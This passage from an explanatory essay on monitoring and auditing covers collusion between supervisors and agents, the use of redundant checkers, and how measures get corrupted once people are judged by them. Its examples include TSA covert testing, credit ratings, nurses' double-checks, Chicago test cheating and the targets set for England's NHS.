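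Testers also find only the failures they think to test for. A team that always hides its fake explosives under shirts will not learn whether screeners would find them in shoes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how TSA chose its covert tests. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2019) quoted GAO's conclusion that TSA was not basing the tests on an assessment of risk, and so had "limited assurance" that one of its offices was targeting the most likely threats. A screener could pass every test in such a programme and still miss the attack that somebody is actually planning. The inspector general, who tests the whole checkpoint, also learns nothing about methods of attack that go untested.

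Then somebody has to act on the result. The department classified a key finding of the 2025 tests as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the inspector general had repeatedly asked the department to lift the restriction so that his staff could discuss the problem with TSA, which had to fix it. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, told lawmakers that her department had implemented all the recommendations, but the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. In Rahman's model, the owner plants the test, learns the result and adjusts the pay. In this case, one official ran the test, and another, who had little to gain from publicity, decided who could hear about the result.

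### What silence is worth

Robinson's contract has a simpler weakness. Friday can tell him what the owner asked for, and Robinson then collects his pay without looking, reporting that Friday worked on days when both of them slept. Rahman acknowledges this, but points out that Robinson might not believe Friday, and he designs payments under which Friday gains nothing by telling the truth. However, he finds that no payments can stop Robinson from buying the information. He thinks the owner could design a contract that survives collusion if there were a second worker.

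The economist Jean Tirole made collusion the central problem of hierarchies in the 1980s. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), he considers an owner, a worker who makes parts, and an engineer who samples the parts for faults. The engineer learns the number of faults without effort, so laziness is not a problem and flat pay is enough to make the engineer honest. But if the worker can reward the engineer privately, the two do best by agreeing that the engineer will report few faults and sharing the gain. In Tirole's starkest case, the engineer's report becomes worthless whatever the owner pays for it.

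In the version that Tirole published in 1986, which Mookherjee sets out, the supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent's job is easier than the agent admits. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot invent it. Let *B* be the amount that hiding the proof is worth to the agent. The supervisor earns *R* for handing it over and *S* for claiming to have found nothing. Since the agent will pay anything up to *B*, there is a bribe that suits both of them whenever *S* + *B* is greater than *R*. To prevent it, the principal needs

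*R* − *S* ≥ *B*.

Reporting must therefore pay the supervisor at least as much extra as concealment is worth to the agent.

Suppose the town compensates its factory for a clean-up that costs either $300,000 or $100,000, and only the factory knows which. The town wants the clean-up in either case, so it has to offer $300,000, and a factory with low costs keeps the extra $200,000. An inspector who charges $20,000 finds proof of low costs on one visit in four. An honest inspector therefore saves the town $50,000 per visit on average, well above the fee. But the factory would pay the inspector up to $200,000 to hide the proof, so the town has to offer the inspector $200,000 to report it. That reward also averages $50,000 per visit, which uses up the entire saving.

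The town could in theory get its money back by charging for the job. An inspector who expects $50,000 in rewards and needs only $20,000 would pay $30,000 for the right to inspect. Mookherjee notes that if the supervisor does not mind risk, the principal loses nothing to collusion. I doubt many towns could recruit on these terms, so the rest of Tirole's solution matters more in practice. The principal asks less of the agent, which leaves less to hide. The town might accept a partial clean-up from a factory that pleads high costs, and pay it less compensation. A low-cost factory then gains less by pretending its costs are high, so the reward for exposing it can fall. The drawback is that the air is dirtier whenever the costs really are high.

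Whether collusion between a supervisor and an agent hurts the principal depends partly on what the supervisor monitors and when the two make their deal. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, shows that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and reports it with hard evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. An auditor who accepts that deal can truthfully say he found nothing. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring costs little and is likely to turn something up.

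Tirole stresses that most bribes are favors rather than money, because cash would be evidence. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a shop with less trouble. Defense contractors hire the civil servants who once dealt with them, and can always say they hired for talent. Tirole also explains why supervisors tend to side with the people below them. The agent knows what the supervisor saw and can tell at once whether the supervisor kept the bargain, while the principal would need years of results to judge the supervisor's loyalty. Because such bargains rest on repeated favors, Tirole recommends keeping the relationships short, as with consultants, French civil servants who move between organizations, and anonymous journal referees. The drawback is that newcomers know less about the work.

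### A second auditor, sometimes

A heavier penalty for the agent can make bribery more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, point out that a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe to avoid it. If the town in the example raised the factory's loss from exposure to $1 million, it would need a $1 million reward to keep the inspector honest.

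Their model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may use the external auditors at random. In the earlier example, suppose that after one inspection in five, chosen at random, the town sends an outsider who always uncovers hidden proof, and that an inspector caught hiding it loses $100,000. Concealment now fails one time in five, so it is worth only $160,000 to the factory, and the inspector expects to lose $20,000 by agreeing to it. A reward of $140,000 is therefore enough to keep the inspector honest, down from $200,000. Whether this saves the town money depends on the outsider's fee.

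It also depends on finding an outsider who never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) drop their earlier assumption that such an outsider exists and let every supervisor be corruptible. If the principal always sends two supervisors, deterring collusion is easy, because she can set them against each other as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two accomplices does better by betraying the other. For example, if only one inspector reports the proof, the town could fine the other for hiding it and pay the one who reported it $110,000. To keep both quiet, the factory would have to pay each of them more than that, and even $220,000 is more than its secret is worth. If both report, the town need not pay the reward at all. This works only if the inspectors cannot hold each other to a promise of silence, which is more plausible for strangers than for longtime colleagues.

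Sending two supervisors every time may be too expensive, so Kofman and Lawarree ask whether the principal can send the second one only sometimes. Under what they consider reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, this works only if she also sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second. The gain probably comes from the uncertainty this creates for the first supervisor and the factory. A second supervisor who has been told knows he has a colleague to betray, and neither that colleague nor the factory can be sure whether he has been told.

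### Keeping the price of a bribe secret

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes a policy in which the principal varies monitors' pay and keeps each monitor's pay secret from the agent, who then doesn't know how large a bribe to offer.

Suppose the factory saves $50,000 by leaving its scrubber off and loses $100,000 if the inspector reports it. The town discovers one false report in four and fires the inspector responsible, who loses a wage of *w*. The inspector will refuse any bribe below *w*/4. If every inspector earns the same wage, it must be $200,000 for the smallest acceptable bribe to equal the factory's $50,000 saving. In general, the wage must be the agent's gain from the offence divided by the chance of catching a false report.

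Now suppose the town pays half its inspectors $200,000 and the other half nothing that they would mind losing. The factory can offer a token bribe, which half of them refuse, and then its expected loss of $50,000 cancels the saving. Or it can offer $50,000, which satisfies everyone and cancels the saving too. Either way it gains nothing by switching off the scrubber, and the town's average wage has fallen from $200,000 to $100,000. By spreading wages more finely between zero and $200,000, the town can bring the average down to about $61,000. With π for the factory's saving, *k* for its loss if reported and *q* for the chance of catching a false report, Ortner and Chassang's formula for this minimum is

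(π/*q*) × [1 − ((*k* − π)/π) × ln(*k*/(*k* − π))].

They compare the better-paid inspectors to the undercover police in Operation Ampscam, who posed as electrical inspectors in New York City and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who has heard of the operation has to wonder whether any inspector, even a corrupt one, is an undercover officer.

The savings from random pay shrink, and can turn into losses, when agents are already unsure how corruptible their monitors are. Some inspectors would feel terrible about taking a bribe and others wouldn't, and the factory can't tell which are which. Ortner and Chassang show that if the cumulative distribution of this private reluctance bends upward over the relevant range, equal pay deters more crime than random pay on the same budget. They also show that randomizing helps if, under equal pay, the agent's best bribe is no more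 than half of what the agent would lose by being reported. The scheme also requires that inspectors be unable to prove their pay to the factory, as they could with a payslip.

Since the principal is unlikely to know any of these distributions, Ortner and Chassang suggest a test that uses only the monitors' own reports. For example, inspectors on low, middle and high pay might report violations on 5%, 10% and 25% of their visits, where the middle wage is the average of the other two. If the town replaced a few middle-paid inspectors with an equal mix of low- and high-paid ones, and factories did not change their behavior, those posts would produce reports on 15% of visits instead of 10%. The same bribes would therefore fail more often, which makes crime less attractive. Comparing total reports before and after a reform is unreliable, because the total can fall either when crime falls or when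 bribery spreads.

### When the client pays the auditor

All these schemes assume that the principal hires the monitor, but in much of commercial auditing the audited party does. The auditor's fees then act as a legal bribe, without any offer or agreement. Suppose the factory's auditor earns a profit of $40,000 a year from the account and expects to keep it for ten years. If reporting an unwelcome figure raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor about $200,000 in expected profit. By Tirole's condition, fear of lawsuits, professional pride or the value of a good name must be worth at least that much to the auditor to keep it honest. Limiting the appointment to three years would cut the sum to about $60,000, which is a good argument for Tirole's short relationships.

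Credit ratings offer an unusually clean test of whether it matters who pays the monitor. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the early 1970s the large American agencies began to charge the bonds' issuers instead. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. Once S&P charged them too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees, where the agency had most to gain from a generous grade, and in bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had most to gain. A change in S&P's methods around the same time would not easily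 explain that pattern.

S&P's earlier grades were not necessarily more accurate, since an agency paid by investors could also be too harsh. Evidence from before the 2008 financial crisis is more damning. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or other debts. They found that a leading agency had often adjusted its main model's results in the issuer's favor, giving the top grade to a larger share of the security. Securities with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades.

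Letting the monitored party choose its monitor can bias the results even if every monitor is honest. Suppose an issuer gets honest provisional grades from three agencies and publishes only the most favorable. If the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on the truth, the published grade will be too favorable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Paying the agencies from a common fund would not remove this bias as long as the issuer could still choose among them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat took both the choice of environmental auditor and control of the auditor's fee away from the plants being audited.

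## What does another layer of checking add?

Even if the factory's town solved every problem of pay and bribery, so that all its monitors honestly reported what they found, it might still not know how many it needed. The value of another monitor would depend mostly on whether it checked the stack itself or only read the report of the monitor below it.

### Layers that read the report below

Let *V* be the true state of the air, *R*₁ the auditor's file, and *R*₂ the report that the inspectorate writes for the ministry using only that file. Information theory measures how much a report reveals about the outcome by their *mutual information*, *I*(*V*;*R*), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about *V* from reading *R*. A standard theorem called the *data-processing inequality* states that

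*I*(*V*;*R*₂) ≤ *I*(*V*;*R*₁).

In words, the inspectorate's report cannot contain more information about the air than the auditor's file did. To see why, note that someone who reads both documents learns the same amount in either order:

*I*(*V*;*R*₁) + *I*(*V*;*R*₂|*R*₁) = *I*(*V*;*R*₂) + *I*(*V*;*R*₁|*R*₂).

The vertical bar means "for someone who has already read". Anyone who has read the file learns nothing more about the air from a report based only on the file, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows.

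Suppose the factory is as likely to be over its limit as under it, and the auditor's verdict is right 90% of the time. The verdict carries about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. If the inspectorate passes the verdict on correctly 90% of the time, its report is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. With one more layer of the same quality, the final report would be right 76% of the time and carry 0.20 bits.

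The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that such losses limit how large a firm can grow. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes him at length. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture down a line. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's sketch of an owl, it was recognizably a cat. The participants were often sure they had left out nothing important. Williamson thought that instructions going down a hierarchy and information coming up it would be distorted in the same way, even if everyone wanted the same thing, and he called the result *control loss*.

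In his model, a subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what the superior intended, so in a firm with *n* levels a fraction *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the intent reaches the bottom. If each of four steps preserves 90% of the intent, about 66% reaches the bottom (0.9⁴). An extra level can still be worthwhile if it gives each manager fewer people to supervise. A hundred workers need two steps if every manager has ten subordinates, and three if every manager has five. If the smaller groups raise *a* from 90% to 95%, 86% of the intent reaches the workers through the longer chain, compared with 81% through the shorter one.

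Mookherjee points out that Williamson's model does not explain where the losses come from. In an audit, they probably depend on what people pass on. A database can carry the figure "80" from the stack to the ministry intact, but it is more likely to lose the auditor's remark that the factory had a week's notice of the visit if the form has no box for it.

Paper review is still useful, because the ministry will read only the headline figure, not the auditor's file. If the file lists readings of 178, 181 and 180 but the headline is 80, a reviewer can correct the headline from those readings. A reviewer who knows that an auditor's probe always reads 10% low can also correct for that. The corrected figure is more accurate, although it contains no more information than the original.

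The inequality also treats the auditor's file as fixed, but auditors who expect a review may prepare a better one. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz modelled this effect in 1978. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, supervisors report honestly but dislike effort, and anyone caught idling loses pay for the idle time. An owner who watches a hundred workers alone can give each only 1% of her time, so they slack. If she watches ten supervisors who each watch ten workers, every supervisor and worker can get up to a tenth of someone's time. Her monitoring keeps the supervisors watching the workers, even though she never sees the workers herself. This depends on her being able to find out how hard a supervisor worked. A reviewer of audit files can do that only when carelessness leaves a trace in the file.

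### Layers that look for themselves

The political scientist Martin Landau argued for duplication in government in 1969. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his objection to reformers who wanted agencies to fit together with no overlap. Without overlap, an organization works only if every part does. If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 37% of the time. Backups make it possible to build a reliable organization from unreliable parts at a reasonable cost. Landau based this on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" can "yield geometric increases in reliability".

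Overlap can also reveal errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Department of Defense, which was paying over $400 million for an average rocket launch. It had no good way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX built a rival rocket that could reach low Earth orbit for under $100 million. An audit of the original supplier might not have revealed the problem, because every invoice could have been in order.

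Landau's argument applies to auditors who each measure the stack, but only for faults that they are able to find. Let *b* be the share of faults that no checker can see, and suppose each checker independently misses a share *p* of the rest. The share that *k* checkers all miss is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*ᵏ.

The table gives the result when each checker misses 30% of the visible faults.

| Number of checkers | Missed if every fault is visible | Missed if 5% are invisible | Missed if 20% are invisible |
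|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 20.2% |

If 5% of faults are invisible to every checker, the second checker lowers the miss rate by 20 percentage points and the fifth by about half a point. The miss rate can't fall below 5%, however many checkers are added.

A worse checker with a different method can therefore be more useful than another good one. Suppose the town has two auditors with stack probes, who together miss 13.6% of faults. A third would bring this down to 7.6%. The town could instead put an air sensor across the road. The sensor is much less reliable than an auditor and misses half of all faults, but it is no worse at noticing faults that stack probes can't detect, such as gas escaping through a second stack, than other faults. Adding it would bring the miss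 rate down to 6.8%.

The formula worked well in a laboratory test by Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to ignore any Fs. People working alone found about 40% of the Es, so two of them working independently should find about 64%. Cymek told other participants that an unseen partner was searching the same images, and then combined their results in pairs. The pairs found 71%, more than predicted, because each member found slightly more than the people working alone did. That difference may have been chance. But several participants found each E, so *b* was practically zero, which few real inspectors can count on.

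The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, because a mark by either person counted. Adding more checkers under this rule increases false alarms further. If each of five inspectors independently fails a clean factory 5% of the time, at least one will fail it 23% of the time. The town might prefer to average their readings or take a majority vote.

How much this helps depends on whether the inspectors make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the average correlation between two inspectors' errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they are identical. If each inspector's error has variance σ², the average of *n* readings has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent readings has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent votes:

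*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five inspectors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to about 4.2, and the limit is 1/*r*, or five, however many inspectors the town adds. If each inspector is typically off by 20 kilograms an hour, the average of five independent readings is off by about 9. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of five is off by about 12, and adding more inspectors can only bring that close to 9. The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for majority votes, including those of AI judges, whose errors are often correlated too.

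A monitor's errors do less harm when they run in the same direction and the aim is to compare agents. In *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv (2002) consider honest monitors who can each take a limited number of measurements. They find that if each monitor's errors tend to go in the same direction, the principal should spread each monitor's measurements over several agents. For example, if a town's auditor has a probe that reads 20 too low, he will report 90 and 120 for two factories that emit 110 and 140, but the difference of 30 will be correct. If a different auditor had visited each factory, the town could not tell whether a low reading came from a cleaner factory or a probe that reads lower. This advantage disappears if the auditor reports only the total for both factories. Even when he reports them separately, the town will not learn that the first factory,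 reported at 90, is breaking a limit of 100.

### Checkers who know about each other

These formulas leave out how people react to having a colleague. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains Sagan's three reasons: each new guard might be working for the attackers, guards might leave the job to one another (*social shirking*), and people who felt safer might take more risks.

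In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much this result depends on the form and size of the reduction. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5% of the current value, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size.

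Bunn noted that nobody had published data on which of these is closest to the truth. A larger force might also have the opposite effect and make each guard more willing to fight, since guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. The results of Ghaffarzadegan's simulation support Sagan on infiltrators and indicate that shirking wastes effort, but they only show what follows from the strengths Ghaffarzadegan assumed.

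NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman notes that more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. He thinks shirking among them helped cause the crash, and he suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better. He may be right, but the reviewers might instead have worked hard and shared a blind spot.

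In a second experiment, Cymek measured effort by the time inspectors spent on each image. First inspectors, who knew someone would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds, people working alone spent 7.6, and second inspectors, who could see marks they believed their partner had made, spent 7.0. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people are more careful when their work will be reviewed and less careful when they review a reliable colleague. In the last quarter of the experiment, Cymek removed the marks to imitate a first inspector who had stopped noticing anything. Pairs still found 67% of the Es in those images, compared with 36% for people working alone, so adding a second person helped even if that person was somewhat less careful.

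Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before giving it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it worked for nurses. Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts.

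Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, which meant that the nurses should not tell each other what they expected to find. The nurses checked independently for 36 of these doses, or 1%. For another 93%, one nurse gave the other information during the check, such as the drug's name. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. It found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one.

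This is good evidence that the checks, as nurses actually performed them, made little difference. However, only 231 of these doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also cannot show whether independent checks work, because it included hardly any. The hospital's paperwork would not have revealed how rare they were. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026) notes that a record that two nurses completed a check does not establish that they checked independently. Other research does not settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, found 13 studies, and only one of the three good-quality studies linked double-checking to fewer errors.

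Westbrook's team later ran a randomized trial in which 82 nurses gave simulated medicines with planted errors. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to notice the errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because independent pairs caught 78% of the errors and nurses working alone caught 66%. Two nurses who each caught 66% would together have caught 89% if both had worked with full effort and their mistakes had been unrelated. The pairs got about half of that improvement. Reduced effort could explain the shortfall, and so could errors that both nurses found hard to see. The miss-rate formula fits the results if about a fifth of the errors were invisible to both nurses, in which case a third nurse would have caught only another 2%.

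The benefit came from experienced nurses, who caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Westbrook argues that hospitals should let nurses decide when they need a second check. The Sydney observations give this some support. When a double-check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they chose to do one and 37 if they did not. But nurses who chose to double-check were also less likely to be doing two things at once. The team adjusted for this, but those nurses may have been more careful in other ways.

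### When the agent chooses where to hide

A factory that wants to save money on its scrubber can plan around what its checkers will overlook, whereas nurses do not plan their mistakes. People similarly learn to raise the figures that others judge them by. Bunn likewise distinguishes between protecting a nuclear site from accidents and protecting it from intelligent attackers, who may think of something its designers did not.

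The share of invisible faults, *b*, then depends on how factories behave as well as on the equipment. Suppose stack probes miss 5% of violations when factories break the rules without much thought. If the factories learn what the probes cannot detect and switch half of their other violations to those kinds, *b* rises to 52.5%. Three inspectors then miss 54% of violations, whereas a single inspector missed 33.5% before the factories adapted.

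Adding inspectors can also lead a factory to hide its violations. Suppose running the scrubber costs $85,000 a year, and the fine for leaving it off is $100,000. For $80,000 a year, the factory could send its gas through a second stack that no inspector knows about. One inspector catches 70% of visible violations, so the factory's cheapest option is to leave the scrubber off openly and pay an average of $70,000 in fines. A second independent inspector raises the chance of being caught to 91% and the average fine to $91,000. The second stack is now the cheapest option, so the factory builds it. The air is as dirty as before, but the inspectors no longer find any violations.

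If the scrubber had cost $75,000 to run, adding the second inspector would have led the factory to switch it on. At $85,000, even a third inspector with the same kind of probe would not change the factory's decision. The town would do better to pay for a search for unlisted stacks, or anything else that raises the cost of hiding emissions above the cost of running the scrubber.

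## What happens to a measure once people are judged by it?

The factory's secret second stack would make the town's inspectors look useless if the town judged them by the number of violations they found, but excellent if it judged them by the share of factories that passed inspection. The air would be equally dirty either way. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that figures tend to become misleading in this way once people use them to make decisions.

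### Campbell's law

Campbell set out the law in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programs, where he treated it as two laws. The more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is supposed to track. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could leave a complaint unrecorded, or record it only after solving the crime. Nobody else kept a list of complaints, so this was hard to check. Plea bargaining made the problem worse, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist whose research Campbell used believed that many of these confessions were false, which would mean that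 the police were closing cases while the real burglars were still free.

In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test and argued, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that under normal teaching such tests could be good indicators of what children know, but not once the score became the goal.

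Campbell's example from Vietnam is the most troubling, because the measure was introduced as a reform. Early estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and unbelievably large, so the US military began to count only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the body count to judge battalions, which gave soldiers a reason to kill more people in a war where fighters were hard to tell from civilians. Campbell blamed this pressure for the massacre at My Lai. An auditor could have confirmed the weekly body count without learning whether the dead were soldiers.

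In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stops being informative, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured, such as the false confessions.

Campbell still favored measuring. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and a teachers' union had monitored a similar project in Seattle. He wanted researchers to study how such people uncovered corruption and to build their role into institutions. He also wanted to know why some figures resisted corruption. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while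 politicians had made little use of the census.

He also urged evaluators to judge programs and refuse to judge individuals. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that he also recommended it out of cowardice, since people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation.

### Why effort moves to the task that pays

A measure can do harm even if nobody lies. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, *t*₁, and higher-order thinking, *t*₂. Tests measure the first, with some random error ε, and nothing measures the second. The school pays her a salary β plus a bonus at the rate α on the test result:

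pay = α(*t*₁ + ε) + β.

In the simplest version, an hour of either kind of teaching is equally tiring. She enjoys her work up to a point, so she will put in some hours for a salary alone and is happy to divide them however the school asks. But if the school adds any bonus for basic skills, she moves all her hours to them, because teaching thinking skills earns her nothing extra. If pupils also need the thinking skills, the school does best to set α to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily reward the builder for finishing on time, but a fixed price is better if that reward leads him to stop paying attention to detail.

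Most teachers would not drop a whole subject for a few dollars, so the shift is probably more gradual in practice. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends four hours a week preparing drills and four preparing discussions. The value to her pupils is the hours on drills multiplied by the hours on discussions, so either kind of teaching is worthless without the other. For each $10 added to the bonus, she spends two more hours on drills, taking one from discussions and one from her free time.

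| Bonus | Hours on drills | Hours on discussions | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $10 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| $20 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $30 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| $40 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Test scores rise with every increase in the bonus, but the value to pupils rises only with the first $10. The second $10 returns it to its starting level, and further increases reduce it to zero. A school that has only the test scores cannot tell how much its pupils are benefiting.

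Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus. If the teacher does not mind risk, it is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The *C* terms describe how quickly the teacher tires, and their ratio is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. In the example this ratio is one half. With no bonus, an extra hour on drills is worth 4 to the pupils, and the half hour it takes from discussions costs them 2, so a bonus helps. With a $20 bonus, an extra hour on drills is worth 2 and costs them 4. If drills made discussions easier to teach, *C*₁₂ would be negative and the case for a bonus would be stronger.

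The school could also divide the work. One teacher could drill basic skills and earn a bonus, and another could lead discussions on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should generally put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

### False answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had falsified their pupils' test results. They had the answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 on the city's standard test between 1993 and 2000. A teacher who fills in answers tends to leave two traces. The class's scores jump and then rise very little, or even fall, the following year, because the pupils did not learn anything extra. The answers also show strange patterns, such as many pupils giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones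 wrong. In ordinary classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, but classrooms with the strangest answers were also much more likely to have scores that jumped and then stalled or fell.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher, because their method missed some cheating. When they tested it by correcting six answers for half of a class on real answer sheets, it detected less than 60% of the cases.

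In spring 2002, a few weeks after the official test, the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. The table shows how many points the pupils had gained in reading since the previous spring.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
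| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average Chicago classroom gained 14.3 points on the official reading test. The likely cheaters ranked highest of the four groups of teachers on that test, well ahead of those whose pupils really had learned a lot. The retest reversed the order. It also revealed teachers who had apparently cheated to hide a bad year, since their pupils had gained only about half as much as usual.

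Until 1996 the test was mainly a way for parents and teachers to see how a child was getting on. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in three grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating rose in low-achieving classrooms but not significantly in high-achieving ones, where neither policy posed much of a threat. Under Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, which flagged 1.1% of classroom tests, each policy raised the chance of cheating in a classroom well below average by roughly half a percentage point or more. The threat of closure seems to have been enough to have this effect, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

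This is unusually good evidence that higher stakes corrupt a measure, but it does not show that the policies failed. Most classrooms showed no sign of this kind of cheating, and Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government gave every National Health Service organization in England a yearly star rating based on about 50 targets, of which a few key ones counted most. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

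Reported waits fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. By March 2003, according to the official figures, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% had waited that long.

Some of this was false. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly suggests that someone had shortened the times that narrowly missed the target.

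Hospitals found ways to meet targets without altering records. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

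The case closest to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model came from an eye department. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. But patient surveys they cite suggest some of it was. In 2002–03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later 77% said so, while the official figure was 96%. Patients may have misjudged how long they waited, but probably by about as much in both years. Waits probably became shorter, though not nearly as short as the hospitals reported.

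### Cleaner air on the days that count

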